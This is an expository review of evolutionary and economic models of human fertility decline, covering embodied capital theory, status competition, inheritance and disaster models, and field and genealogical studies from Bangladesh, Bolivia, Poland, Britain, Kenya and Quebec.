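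They required their theory to be consistent with natural selection, to explain the behaviour of hunter-gatherers as adaptive, and to predict how people respond to conditions their ancestors never met. On the third requirement, the theory partly answers Lam's complaint that evolutionary theories do not specify in advance what parents will prefer, because it predicts that fertility will fall most among people who gain most from education. But it does not predict by how much, and it would have been hard to derive a target of two children from what Kaplan knew about foragers.

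Lawson and Mace review other mismatch hypotheses. One is that people evolved to want sex, and contraception prevents this desire from leading to births. Daniel Pérusse found in 1993 that wealthier men had sex more often, and proposed that without contraception they would have had more children than poorer men. But fertility in Europe began to fall when couples still relied on withdrawal, and the hypothesis does not explain why they wanted fewer children.

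Lesley Newson and others blame low fertility on the breakup of networks of relatives. Relatives gain genetically when someone has a child, so they have a reason to encourage it, whereas friends do not. In role-playing experiments, people playing a relative were more likely than people playing a friend to give advice that favoured having children. Newson's hypothesis and Kaplan's could both be right, because people may receive less encouragement to have children while also responding to the rising cost of education.

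Lawson and Mace point out that Kaplan's hypothesis and the adaptive hypothesis share a prediction. If richer parents have fewer children because of what children cost, then an additional child should reduce what they can give their other children more than it would in a poor family. Researchers can test this prediction without following families for several generations.

### Tests in Bangladesh, Bolivia and Poland

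The anthropologist Mary Shenk and colleagues compared Kaplan's kind of explanation with rival explanations in *A model comparison approach shows stronger support for economic models of fertility* (2013). They worked in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh where fertility fell from 6.7 births per woman in 1966 to 2.6 in 2010. According to a news report, *Study on human fertility models find those based on economics the most* (2013), they interviewed 799 women aged 20 to 64 who had been married for at least five years.

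Shenk and her team sorted explanations of fertility decline into three groups. In the first, people have fewer children because fewer children die. In the second, they respond to the costs and benefits of children, including the return on education. In the third, they copy others or pick up new ideas about family size. The team then compared how strongly the data supported each group. This is more informative than testing each one separately, because all three may predict some of the same differences between women.

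The economic explanations did best, whether the team counted all births or only surviving children. In comments carried by Medical News Today, Shenk pointed to higher education, formal employment and the shift away from farming. Women's own wages are unlikely to be the main reason, because only 5 percent of the women in the Matlab sample had ever worked for wages. The result is good evidence that the costs and benefits of children matter, but it does not favour Kaplan's theory over Becker's, since both belong to the economic group.

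Kristin Snopkowski ran a more specific test in San Borja, a town in the Bolivian lowlands, using interviews with about 500 women. In *Testing Hypotheses of the Demographic Transition in San Borja, Bolivia* (Snopkowski, 2011), she found support for a combination of embodied capital theory and the spread of knowledge about contraception. Women who expected to invest more in each child had fewer births, as Kaplan's theory predicts. The behaviour of other women she knew also predicted when a woman had her first child and how many she went on to have. Women whose jobs were hard to combine with childcare had their first child later but did not go on to have fewer children.

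Expected investment is closer to the cause Kaplan proposes than education or income is. But a woman who already has seven children may expect to spend little on each because she has so many, in which case family size affects expected investment rather than the reverse.

Snopkowski, Towner and colleagues (2016), in *Pathways from Education to Fertility Decline*, compared Matlab and San Borja with a third population, 1,995 women in 22 communities in rural Poland. They used structural equation modelling, which estimates several linked regressions together, to separate the ways education might lower fertility. The table shows how four other factors were related to a woman's number of births.

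| | Matlab | San Borja | Rural Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher child mortality nearby | More births | More births | No clear relationship |
| Better-educated husband | Fewer births | No clear relationship | Fewer births |
| Friends and siblings with more children | More births | Weak, friends only | More births |
| Greater household wealth | More births with land, no clear relationship with income | Fewer births | More births |

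Embodied capital theory predicts that education lowers fertility because educated parents invest more in each child, while wealth raises it because wealthier parents can afford more children. The Polish results fit both predictions. In Matlab, the prediction about wealth held for land but not for income, and in San Borja, wealthier women had fewer births even after Snopkowski and colleagues controlled for education. Women's work had no direct negative effect on the number of births in any of the three places. In rural Poland, working women had slightly more children after accounting for their later start.

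The social network explanation had the most consistent support. Women with more education had friends and siblings with fewer children, and women with such friends and siblings tended to have fewer children themselves. Women may copy the people around them, or friends and neighbours may make similar choices because they face the same schools, jobs and prices. Snopkowski and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and they caution that their correlational method cannot establish causes.

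The Polish data are a stronger challenge to an explanation based only on each family's own costs. In *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2014), Heidi Colleran and her co-authors found that fertility fell faster in communities with higher average education, regardless of a woman's own education and other characteristics of the community. A woman with little schooling therefore tended to have fewer children if her neighbours were well educated. Kaplan could reply that schools and jobs are better in such places, so the woman's children have more to gain from education. But if she is copying her neighbours, her fertility can fall even if investing in her own children would benefit them no more than before.

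### What another child costs British mothers

Lawson and Mace tested whether richer parents find additional children more costly, using a study that tracked families in the Bristol area from pregnancies in the early 1990s. Four times in the child's first seven years, mothers rated how difficult it was to afford food, rent, heating, clothes and things for the child, scoring each from 0 to 3 for a maximum of 15. The analysis covered 11,257 mothers and adjusted for factors such as housing, social support and whether the father lived with them.

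Compared with having one child, having two raised the hardship score by 0.28, three by 0.56, four by 0.89 and five or more by 1.30. The next table divides mothers by weekly household income after tax and shows how much each step added. A dash marks a change that Lawson and Mace could not distinguish from zero.

| | Under £200 | £200 to £399 | £400 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two children instead of one | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
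| Three instead of two | – | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Four or more instead of three | – | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A second child was hardest on the poorest families, as one would expect if money makes children easier to raise. Beyond two children, poor mothers reported no clear increase in hardship, but better-off mothers did. The pattern by education was similar. For mothers with degrees, a second child made no detectable difference to hardship, but having four or more children instead of three increased it by 0.65.

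Lawson and Mace suggest that the welfare state may explain the difference. If it guarantees basic schooling, health care and housing, a poor family loses little of these when another child arrives, whereas a richer family has to divide its money for extras the state does not provide among more children. This supports the prediction that Kaplan's hypothesis shares with the adaptive one, but two details weaken this support. Middle-income mothers found a third child harder to afford than the richest mothers did. The researchers also gave the maximum score for rent or heating whenever social security paid the bill, so another child could not raise those scores, and many of the families affected must have been poor.

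The effects are small too. Having four or more children instead of three added 0.40 to the score of a high-income family, but such families scored 3.23 points lower than the poorest ones. High-income parents could evidently have afforded another child without approaching the hardship that poor families reported. If the cost of children explains why they stopped, they must have wanted much more for each child than food, heating and clothes.

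Education was related to family size mainly through timing. When the study began, mothers with a degree had 0.49 fewer children than the least qualified mothers of the same age, but they then had 0.05 more children a year. At that rate they would have nearly caught up after ten years. Lawson and Mace still conclude that education reduces the final number of children, and their sample left out women who never had any. Among mothers, though, the figures fit Kaplan's emphasis on delay better than the idea that educated parents choose smaller families.

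### Competition for status

Parents may want more for each child because they compare it with other people's children. In *Status Competition, Inequality, and Fertility*, Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper (2016) added this possibility to the theory of embodied capital. Parents in their model invest in a child's embodied capital (its health, strength and skills) and in its status (its relative rank within a society). Under conditions like those of the demographic transition, they invest more in both and have substantially fewer children. Fertility falls most when inequality is high and competition for status is intense.

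A contest between two families, much simpler than the published model, shows why inequality could have this effect. Suppose their children compete for one good job, worth $G$ more than the alternative. If one family spends $x$ on preparing its child and the other spends $y$, the first child gets the job with probability $x/(x+y)$. The first family's expected gain is

$$\frac{Gx}{x+y} - x$$

and it does best when $Gy/(x+y)^2 = 1$. Since the other family faces the same choice, both spend $G/4$. If the good job is worth 40 more than the alternative, each family spends 10. If the gap widens to 80, each spends 20, although each child still has only an even chance of getting the job. Suppose each child also costs 10 to feed and a family has 120 to spend on all its children. It could afford six children before the gap widened and only four afterwards.

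Schooling can make everyone's children more productive at once, but one child can rise in rank only if another falls. Parents can therefore keep spending money on competition for rank in a society where nearly all children are already healthy and educated. Paul Hooper said in an announcement by Emory University (2016) that fertility had declined most in places with intense competition for jobs and an overwhelming choice of goods that signal status.

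The history of inequality fits this prediction poorly. *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality* (2015), by Colleran and co-authors, notes that wealth inequality tends to fall for a time during the demographic transition. If inequality drove the decline in fertility, fertility should have risen during that period, or at least fallen more slowly. Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper could answer that competition intensified even as inequality fell, because parents' spending has more influence on a child's eventual social position in a society with schools and open labour markets. To test this, researchers would have to measure the intensity of competition separately from inequality.

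A more recent account, *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026), suggests one way to separate them. It proposes that people's plans for children depend on income, housing and how much their surroundings expose them to comparison with others. If so, people with the same income and housing should want fewer children when they are more exposed to comparison.

Heavy spending on status could still raise fitness if high-ranking people left many more descendants than everyone else. Hooper doubts that it does today. In *Conspicuous consumption may drive fertility down* (2016), he says that evolved psychology "may be misfiring", because human brains evolved in a world without almost limitless communities, anonymous dealings with strangers or vast numbers of status goods.

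## Models in which fewer children leave more descendants

Kaplan and Hooper think that pursuing wealth and status no longer brings people more descendants. Other researchers have built models in which it still could, because a family that has fewer children in one generation more than makes up the difference in later ones. Any such model has to address Lam's objection that if having few children is best for the parents, it should also be best for their children and grandchildren, so the extra descendants would never be born. In some of the models they are born because rich descendants have larger families, while in others the rich line outlasts poorer ones.

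### What the smaller family has to make up

A couple with two children starts with half as many descendants as a couple with four. Suppose the members of the smaller line then have $a$ times as many children as those of the larger line in each of the next three generations. They draw level when

$$2a^3 = 4, \qquad a = \sqrt[3]{2} \approx 1.26$$

They therefore need 26 percent more children than the other line in every generation for about ninety years.

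This assumes that the advantage stays the same size, but family advantages usually fade. Suppose that it halves each generation on a logarithmic scale, so that a 41 percent advantage falls to 19 percent, then 9, then 4. The total gain over all later generations is

$$a \times a^{1/2} \times a^{1/4} \times \dots = a^2$$

which reaches 2 only if $a$ is at least 1.41. A family that starts with a smaller advantage never catches up, however long it waits. If each generation keeps three-quarters of the advantage instead of half, a starting advantage of 19 percent is enough. The adaptive hypothesis therefore depends as much on how well families hold on to an advantage as on how large it is at first.

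### When wealth is worth more than another child

Property is one advantage that parents can pass on almost intact. In *For Love or Money*, Rogers (1995) asks which reproductive strategies natural selection favours when children can inherit wealth, a subject he had also written about in 1990. He argues that it makes no sense to equate fitness with number of children under these conditions, because parents with many children may eventually have fewer descendants than parents with fewer but wealthier children.

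A simple calculation shows when they would. Suppose parents divide wealth $W$ equally among $n$ children, and let $V(w)$ be the reproductive value of a child who inherits $w$. The parents' total is

$$F(n) = nV(W/n)$$

This is the Smith-Fretwell problem with wealth in place of food. By the same reasoning, another heir lowers the total only if $wV'(w)$ is greater than $V(w)$, meaning that a 10 percent larger inheritance raises a child's reproductive value by more than 10 percent.

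Wealth can have such a large effect near a threshold, such as the smallest farm that will feed a family or the bride-price a man needs to marry. Well above the threshold, each extra acre usually adds less than the one before, and the parents would do better to have another heir. A model of inherited wealth can therefore favour small families among people in danger of falling below the threshold, but it is harder to see why it would favour them among people comfortably above it.

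### Camel herders and their sons

Ruth Mace built a threshold of this kind into a model of the Gabbra, camel herders in the dry north of Kenya. She described it in 2000 in Cronk, Chagnon and Irons's collection *Adaptation and Human Behavior*. A Gabbra man needs a herd to support a wife and children, and he almost always gets it from his father. Daughters receive a small dowry at most, and their parents usually get back more than that in bride-price. Mace therefore counts only sons, and doubles the cost of raising each one because parents have, on average, one daughter for every son.

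Every two years for thirty years, a couple in the model decides whether to have another baby, given the size of its herd and the number of its living sons. Ten years after that, it decides how many sons will share the herd. In the meantime, children may die, and each year has a one-in-five chance of drought. In a normal year, births exceed deaths in the herd by 11 percent, and in a drought deaths exceed births by 14 percent. The family also has to live off the animals, and its fitness is zero if it loses them all.

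If $R(w)$ is the reproductive value of a newly married couple with $w$ camels, sharing those camels equally among $i$ sons is worth $i \times R(w/i)$. Mace starts with a guess for $R$, works backwards through the couple's life to find the best decision at every point, and repeats the process with the result as a better guess until the answer stops changing. This method, called dynamic programming, deals with Lam's objection because the sons follow the same rules as their parents. Sons who start with bigger herds can support more children, so the extra descendants do appear in later generations.

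The table uses invented numbers to show the choice facing a father with 30 camels.

| Heirs | Camels for each | Sons each heir will raise | Grandsons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

Three heirs are best because a son's prospects worsen quickly once he has fewer than ten camels. A father with 60 camels should have six heirs and give ten to each. In Mace's model, too, richer parents should endow more sons rather than give each a bigger herd, and leaving everything to one son makes sense only for the poor.

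Mace then changed the environment to see what would make families smaller.

| Change | Sons in a completed family | Herd each son inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Droughts half as frequent | More | Slightly smaller |
| Deaths a tenth as common | About the same, from fewer births | Little changed |
| Raising a child costs twice as much | Far fewer, mostly two | Larger |

Only the higher cost of children produced anything like the demographic transition. Mace suggests that schooling could raise this cost through fees and the loss of children's labour. She also cites a study of nineteenth-century France, where fertility fell markedly after the law stopped parents from leaving everything to the eldest son. Parents who have to split a farm equally can keep it whole only by having fewer heirs.

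Two sons and as many daughters make a family of about four children, which is fewer than the six or so among the Gabbra women Mace studied but still not small by modern standards. Mace thinks a similar model could favour very small families where daughters cost as much as sons and inherit equally. That is plausible, but she did not calculate it, and having two heirs of either sex would still mean having two children rather than one.

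### Why richer families might still be smaller

Richer couples have more children in every version of Mace's model, and Mace notes that Rogers's model gives the same result. The problem Vining raised was that richer couples in modern societies had fewer. Mace answers that a modern society contains several groups whose children cost different amounts to raise. Suppose poor farmers have four children and prosperous farmers five, while junior doctors have two and senior doctors three. Wealthier people have more children within each occupation, but if all the doctors are richer than all the farmers, the richer group has smaller families.

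Some data fit this explanation. In *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia*, the reproductive fitness of women past childbearing age was lowest in urban areas but rose with wealth in every region. Mace also cites figures that Hubback published in 1957 on women who graduated from English universities between 1930 and 1950. Among those from Oxford and Cambridge, the 72 women with first-class degrees averaged 2.32 children and the 19 with pass degrees averaged 2.0. At other universities, the averages for the same two groups were 2.02 and 1.57. Graduates with higher family incomes also tended to have more children.

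But these comparisons do not show that small families maximize fitness. Becker would also expect richer people to have more children if the cost of a child stayed the same, and senior doctors could have more children than junior ones even if both groups had too few to maximize fitness.

### Families that survive a crash

In *More Status or More Children?* (1999), Boone and Kessler proposed that status matters most during famines, epidemics and other disasters. If high-status families are more likely to survive these disasters, and the disasters come often enough, limiting births to keep that status can leave a family with more descendants after many generations.

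Suppose one family has two children, each with a 0.3 chance of surviving a crash, and another has four, each with a 0.1 chance. The expected numbers of survivors are

$$2 \times 0.3 = 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4 \times 0.1 = 0.4$$

so the smaller family does better. A line half as large draws level only if its members are at least twice as likely to survive. If each child's survival is independent of the others', the smaller family also has a 51 percent chance of keeping at least one child, against 34 percent for the larger.

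Comparing lines over a mixture of good and bad generations is less simple, because each generation's survivors are the parents of the next. Growth therefore multiplies from one generation to the next. If a line changes in size by factors $R_1, R_2, \dots, R_t$, its average growth per generation is the geometric mean of those factors:

$$G = (R_1R_2 \cdots R_t)^{1/t}$$

Suppose one line triples in good generations and shrinks to a quarter of its size in bad ones, while another grows by half in good generations and loses a fifth in bad ones. If good and bad generations alternate, the first line has the higher arithmetic mean growth factor (1.63 against 1.15), but the second has the higher geometric mean (1.10 against 0.87). If each line starts with 100 people, the first has 24 after ten generations and the second has 249, so avoiding heavy losses can matter more than growing quickly.

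The geometric mean is the right measure if a disaster strikes the whole lineage at once. If relatives live far apart and suffer separate misfortunes, good and bad luck partly cancel out within each generation, and the ordinary average is a better guide. Caution is therefore more advantageous in a model built on epidemics and famines than in one where each family faces a separate risk of ruin.

How frequent the crashes must be depends on how much the cautious line holds back. Suppose its members have a fraction $f$ as many children as other people in every generation and are $s$ times as likely to survive a crash. If crashes hit a share $c$ of generations, the cautious line gains on the others when

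$$f s^c > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > \frac{-\ln f}{\ln s}$$

The table shows the longest average gap between crashes at which caution still pays.

| Children in the cautious line | Three times as likely to survive | Ten times as likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 1.6 generations | 3.3 generations |
| A quarter fewer | 3.8 generations | 8 generations |
| A tenth fewer | 10 generations | 22 generations |

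Halving the number of children once, just before a disaster, can clearly leave a family with more descendants, but halving it in every generation does so only if disasters are extremely common or high status almost guarantees survival. A disaster every few centuries could favour a family that has slightly fewer children than it could support, but not one that has half as many.

Sergey Orlov later explored the same idea at IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. His summary of the work had little or no scientific review. Each generation in his model chooses how much to consume, how many children to have, how far to educate them and what to leave them. When the gap between the lowest and highest wages is small, the best strategy is to have as many children as the family can afford and neglect their education. When the gap is large, it is best to have fewer children and educate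 them as far as possible. Minor disasters do not change this, but severe ones make it best to invest in status whatever the wage gap.

These results assume that high status protects people in a crisis. It may well do so in a famine, because the rich can buy food. But epidemics can kill well-fed people, and a revolution may be most dangerous for families at the top.

Explaining how a preference evolved also doesn't show that it is adaptive now. Past crashes might have favoured people who put status before additional children, but small families today would benefit only if there are more crashes. If severe crashes have stopped, Boone and Kessler's mechanism becomes part of the mismatch hypothesis, because it would explain why people have a preference that no longer raises their fitness.

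### Resource advantages that snowball

Wealth can also help a family last if it makes further wealth easier to get. Hill and Reeve (2005) modelled this in *Low fertility in humans as the evolutionary outcome of snowballing resource games* as a game in which families divide their effort between investing in offspring and generating resources. They looked for the evolutionarily stable division, which no rare alternative can beat once everyone else has adopted it. Their model applies where a lineage's survival depends strongly on the resources it builds up over the long term.

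A much simpler game shows how this could lower fertility. Suppose a family spends a share $x$ of its resources on acquiring more and the rest on children, while its rivals spend a share $y$ on acquiring more. Let its long-run success be

$$(1-x)\left(\frac{x}{y}\right)^k$$

where $k$ measures how strongly a lineage's survival depends on getting ahead of its rivals. Differentiating with respect to $x$ gives the best share:

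$$x = \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a family could raise eight children by spending everything on them, it should have four when $k$ is 1 and two when $k$ is 3. When $k$ is 3, a family that went back to having four would have twice as many children as its rivals, but only 30 percent of their chance of lasting. Once every family has two children, however, none has an advantage. This resembles the contest for status in Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper's theory, except that here the winners leave more descendants.

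Compounding makes $k$ larger. After ten generations, a family whose wealth grows 10 percent more per generation than its neighbours' is 2.6 times as rich, if it never loses or divides the fortune. Hill and Reeve predict lower fertility where resources are more plentiful and where working harder to generate them could sharply improve the survival of descendant lineages. They offer this as an explanation of why richer people have fewer children, both within and between populations.

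Their model therefore addresses Vining's problem more directly than Mace's does, but it depends on a strong link between wealth and the survival of a lineage. If poor lineages are almost as likely to last as rich ones, $k$ is close to zero and families should spend nearly everything on children. The advantage also has to last long enough to compound, despite inheritance taxes, bad investments and division among heirs.

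*Patrimony and the Evolution of Risk-Taking* describes a related model, in which families gamble with inherited wealth instead of limiting births. At first, families that gamble expect no more children than cautious families, and fewer if the odds are unfair. But the winners pass on their wealth, so the surviving gambling lines become richer over time and eventually have more children than the cautious ones. A member of such a line who wanted the most children in the next generation would stop gambling, but the line would then lose its wealth and die out in competition with those that continued. The model shows that the line with the most children in one generation can lose in the long run, but not that small families today will leave more descendants.

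### The value of a child's condition

Camels, status and savings are examples of what biologists call an individual's state. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, use the term for any biologically important feature of an organism or its situation, such as its energy reserves or the size of its territory. Reproductive value depends on state, so two children can contribute very different amounts to their parents' fitness. McNamara and Houston applied this idea to human biology in a 2006 essay.

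An example with asexual organisms shows how much condition can matter. Suppose a parent in good condition can raise either two offspring in good condition or four offspring, one in good condition and three in poor condition. A parent in poor condition always raises one offspring, also in poor condition. The table compares a line whose parents in good condition raise two offspring with a line whose parents in good condition raise four. The last two columns assume that half the offspring born in good condition fall into poor condition before they breed.

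| Generation | Two offspring | Four offspring | Two, with slipping | Four, with slipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 64 | 19 | 7 | 6.9 |

If offspring keep their good condition, the line that raises two is ahead by the fourth generation. If half of them lose it, that line doesn't get ahead until the sixth generation, and then only just. It would never catch up if parents in poor condition raised as many offspring as those in good condition. Anyone who uses this model to argue that small human families are adaptive therefore has to show that well-provided children have more children than others do, not just better lives.

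McNamara and colleagues point out that timing also matters, because early offspring start reproducing sooner and so can be worth more than late ones. In 175 years, a family that has its children at 25 goes through seven generations, while one that has them at 35 goes through five. If both grow by 20 percent per generation, the first becomes 3.6 times its original size and the second 2.5 times. Since educated people tend to have children later, their descendants would have to make up this loss as well, at least while the population is growing. In a shrinking population, having children later is an advantage.

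### Fewer than the maximum, or fewer than replacement

In the table above, each parent needs one offspring for replacement, so the successful line, which raises two per parent, corresponds to human couples with four surviving children. Like Mace's herders, this line has fewer offspring than it could but enough to grow. Such a model can explain why people have fewer children than they could, but not why they have only one or two.

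A line whose members always have too few children to replace themselves will shrink. Its share of the population can grow only if other lines shrink faster. At South Korea's 2025 fertility rate of 0.80, and ignoring deaths in childhood, 100 people would have about 40 children, 16 grandchildren and 6 great-grandchildren. A line that started at the same size but had two children per couple would still number 100. If the population then crashed, members of the smaller line would have to be more than fifteen times as likely to survive for both lines to have the same number of survivors.

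Of the mechanisms considered here, snowballing competition comes closest to explaining fertility this low. In the simplified game, each family only has to outlast its rivals, so nothing prevents all of them from having too few children to replace themselves. When $k$ is 4, the family that could have raised eight children has 1.6. But this number results from choosing a large $k$. Hill and Reeve themselves predict whether fertility rises or falls with resources. To predict 1.6 children in a particular country, they would need to know how much wealth improves a lineage's chances there.

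Under Boone and Kessler's mechanism, very low fertility can be adaptive for a short time before a crash, but the survivors would then need large families to rebuild the line. If parents in every generation have only one child, the line never recovers, so being well placed for a recovery doesn't benefit them.

### When almost every child survives

In a country where 99 percent of children survive to adulthood, even perfect survival would give a rich family only about 1 percent more adult children than others. With that advantage in every generation, a line that started half as large would need 69 generations, or about 2,000 years, to catch up. Unless there is a disaster, nearly all the gain has to come from descendants who are more likely to become parents or who have larger families.

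Wealth could still help people find partners and avoid childlessness. If a privileged upbringing reduced the chance of remaining childless from 20 to 10 percent, the share of people who became parents would rise from 80 to 90 percent, an increase of 12.5 percent. A family with two children instead of four needs a 26 percent advantage in each of three generations to make up the difference. The increase in parenthood would provide less than half of that, even if it lasted all three generations.

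Mace (2014) argued in *When not to have another baby* that siblings compete for their parents' investment in rich countries too, and that this competition may even be stronger there. She left open whether it is strong enough to affect fitness, and whether modern conditions have lasted long enough for people to have adapted to them. She wrote that child mortality was probably the most important source of selection on fertility decisions, so it is unclear how much selection remains now that few children die.

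These models may not apply to modern families. McNamara and colleagues list among the assumptions behind adaptive explanations a stationary environment, in which an organism's ancestors faced a similar situation to its own. They expect animals to follow simple rules that work well in natural conditions but can fail badly elsewhere. For example, birds that prefer to incubate the largest egg will try to sit on artificial objects too big to be eggs. Similarly, parents who follow a rule such as "give each child at least as good a start as the neighbours' children have" might do well among herders but have too few children in a modern city.

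*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* argues that modern low fertility clearly does not maximize fitness. A model can show that having fewer children would leave more descendants if those descendants were wealthy and had enough additional children or survived enough disasters, but it cannot show whether they do. Goodman and colleagues found no such reproductive gain in Uppsala, Sweden. Their finding does not contradict Galor and Moav's theory, in which parents who invested heavily in each child had a reproductive advantage before industrialization.

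## Selection for investing parents before industrialization

Whether children who are well provided for go on to have large families depends on what limits family size. Most couples in rich countries today who stop at two could feed a third child. Before industrialization, income often set the limit, so parents who made their children better earners could also gain more grandchildren. Galor and Moav (2002), in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, argue that this advantage spread a preference for investing in children, which eventually helped start the Industrial Revolution.

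### Two kinds of parent

The model begins in what economists call a Malthusian economy. The amount of land is fixed, so when better tools or crops raise output, the population grows until income per head falls back to near subsistence. Galor and Moav cite estimates that output per head in Western Europe grew by only 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1820.

Parents in this economy maximize

$$u = (1-\gamma)\ln c + \gamma(\ln n + \beta \ln h)$$

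where $c$ is their own consumption, $n$ the number of children and $h$ each child's human capital, meaning its skill and earning power. The weight $\gamma$ is the same for everyone, but $\beta$, the weight on child quality, varies between families. The "quality type" has a high $\beta$ and the "quantity type" a low one, and children always inherit their parent's type.

Each parent has one unit of time. A child takes up $\tau$ of it however it is raised, and a further $e$ if the parent educates it. Parents must first work long enough to buy a minimum level of consumption, $\tilde{c}$. If $z$ is what they would earn by working all the time, poor parents have

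$$n = \frac{1-\tilde{c}/z}{\tau+e}$$

children. Educating children makes each one more expensive, which lowers $n$. But parents who were themselves educated have a higher $z$, which raises it. Once $z$ reaches $\tilde{c}/(1-\gamma)$, parents spend a fixed share $\gamma$ of their time on children, and earning more no longer increases the number.

The table uses invented figures, with $\tilde{c}$ at 40, $\gamma$ at 0.5 and $\tau$ at 0.2. In the first three rows, only quality parents educate their children, which takes an extra 0.05 units of time per child and raises each child's adult earnings by 28 percent. In the last row, both types educate their children, and each child takes 0.4 units of a quantity parent's time or 0.5 units of a quality parent's. Each child has a single parent in the model, so one child per parent keeps the population steady.

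| Conditions | Income, quantity type | Income, quality type | Children, quantity type | Children, quality type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near subsistence | 50 | 64 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Slightly richer | 62.5 | 80 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable | 80 | 102 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Rich, with rapid technical change | 200 | 260 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

Near subsistence, the quality type has 50% more children than the quantity type, so its share of the population grows. The first parents with the new preference do not have this advantage, because nobody educated them. On an income of 50, they would have only 0.8 children each. But those children would earn 64 and have 1.5 children each, so the first parents would have 1.2 grandchildren each, compared with 1 for their neighbours.

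This is the pattern the adaptive hypothesis requires, with fewer children leading to more grandchildren. It also avoids Lam's objection that children who share their parents' preferences should have small families too. The educated children invest heavily in each child but can afford more children than anyone else, so after the first generation the successful families are larger than their neighbours'. Selection in the model therefore favours educating children, and favours having fewer of them only in the first generation, when parents must do so to educate them.

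### Why the advantage reverses

As the quality type spreads, average education rises and technology improves faster. Because education helps people adapt to new technology, faster progress raises the return to education until even the quantity type starts investing in it. Technical progress and education then reinforce each other, and incomes rise above subsistence.

Higher incomes remove the quality type's reproductive advantage. In the third row of the table, both types can spend half their time on children, and the quantity type has more because each child takes less time. In the example, the quantity type overtakes the quality type at an income of about 67, while subsistence still limits the quantity type's births.

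Fertility falls for both types when rapid technical change makes schooling more valuable. In England and Wales, average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906. Annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 in England fell from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Galor and Moav note that once progress is fast enough, this fall in fertility would happen without any further natural selection.

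In the long run, the quantity type takes over the whole population. Growth slows but continues, because technical change still gives quantity-type parents a reason to educate their children. Galor and Moav add that both types might survive if people imitated the quality type.

The model therefore predicts the inverse relationship between success and fertility that troubled Vining. It does not support low fertility as a long-term strategy, because in the model the parents who invest most in each child leave the fewest descendants after industrialization. The predicted relationship fits the twentieth century better than it fits rich countries now, where fertility varies little with income.

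### Waiting for a first birth in Quebec

Historical records rarely show how much parents valued education, so in *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation*, Galor and Klemp (2014) studied fecundity instead. They reasoned that couples who conceived less easily would have fewer children and invest more in each. They used a genealogy of 471,412 people, reconstructed from Quebec's parish registers and covering births up to 1799.

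They inferred fecundity from the wait between wedding and first birth, as Klemp and Weisdorf did for English families. Couples in early Quebec usually started trying for a baby when they married. First births rose sharply from the 35th week after the wedding, nearly a third came between the 36th and 44th weeks, and only 7.9 percent came earlier. Unlike the total number of births, this wait cannot be affected by the deaths of earlier children.

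The main sample contained 3,798 people born in Quebec before the end of 1685 who had at least one great-great-grandchild. They averaged 9.7 children, of whom 4.6 lived to 40. Galor and Klemp compared siblings with each other and adjusted for differences such as age at marriage, literacy and place of birth.

The typical couple had its first child 53 weeks after marriage, but couples whose first child came at 65 weeks had the most descendants in the long run. They differed from couples whose first child came at 38 weeks in the following ways:

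| Descendants | Difference |
|---|---|
| Children | 0.3 fewer |
| Grandchildren | 0.4 more |
| Great-grandchildren | 8.4 more |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 15.7 more |

The children of less fecund couples were more likely to survive and marry, and they married younger and were better educated. The published version of the study, *Human genealogy reveals a selective advantage to moderate fecundity* (Galor and Klemp, 2019), also concludes that moderate fecundity maximized the number of descendants.

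This is the most direct evidence that parents could leave more descendants by having fewer children. But these parents had only about 3 percent fewer children, in a population that averaged almost ten, so the result does not imply that a couple who stopped at two would have left many descendants.

The wait for a first birth is also a noisy measure of fecundity. A couple with a 20 percent chance of conceiving each month has a 26 percent chance of still waiting after six months. This randomness is useful for estimating the effect of a slightly smaller family, because luck is unrelated to wealth or health. But children cannot inherit their parents' luck, so selection can act only on the part of the delay that comes from lasting differences between couples, and those differences may affect children in other ways.

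As in the English study, better health among fecund couples could hide some of the benefit of a smaller family. The benefit could also be exaggerated if a husband worked elsewhere in the first months of marriage, since his absence might delay a birth while his earnings helped his children. Comparing siblings removes much of the difference in family background, but one sister may still marry a richer man than another.

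Galor and Klemp also excluded couples who took more than two years to conceive, because illness or an error in the records might explain the delay. They report that the result held when they used other methods to include these couples, and when they added family lines that had died out.

Labuda, Harding and colleagues (2022), in *The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome*, also studied Quebec, tracing settlers' descendants down to people who married between 1931 and 1960. The number of a couple's children who married best predicted how many descendants the couple had. This is still compatible with Galor and Klemp's result, since a couple with slightly fewer births could have more children who survived and married. But it suggests that any benefit of restraint came largely through getting more children to adulthood and marriage, so the benefit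 would be smaller where nearly all children survive.

Quebec is also an odd place to test a theory about scarcity, because settlers there had far more land than they could fill. In Galor and Moav's model, the quality type gains its advantage when incomes are close to subsistence. Galor and Klemp compare the settlers to early humans spreading into new territory. If the comparison is right, their finding applies to periods of expansion, and it is less clear whether moderate fecundity was also an advantage in the crowded villages of Europe.

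### Status and family size in Wittgenstein

Records from pre-industrial European communities can show whether richer parents had more surviving children and whether their advantages lasted. *Producing sons reduces lifetime reproductive success of subsequent offspring in pre-industrial Finns* reports that rich Finns who survived to 15 had an average of 4.8 births, compared with 4.7 for the middle class and 2.5 for the poor.

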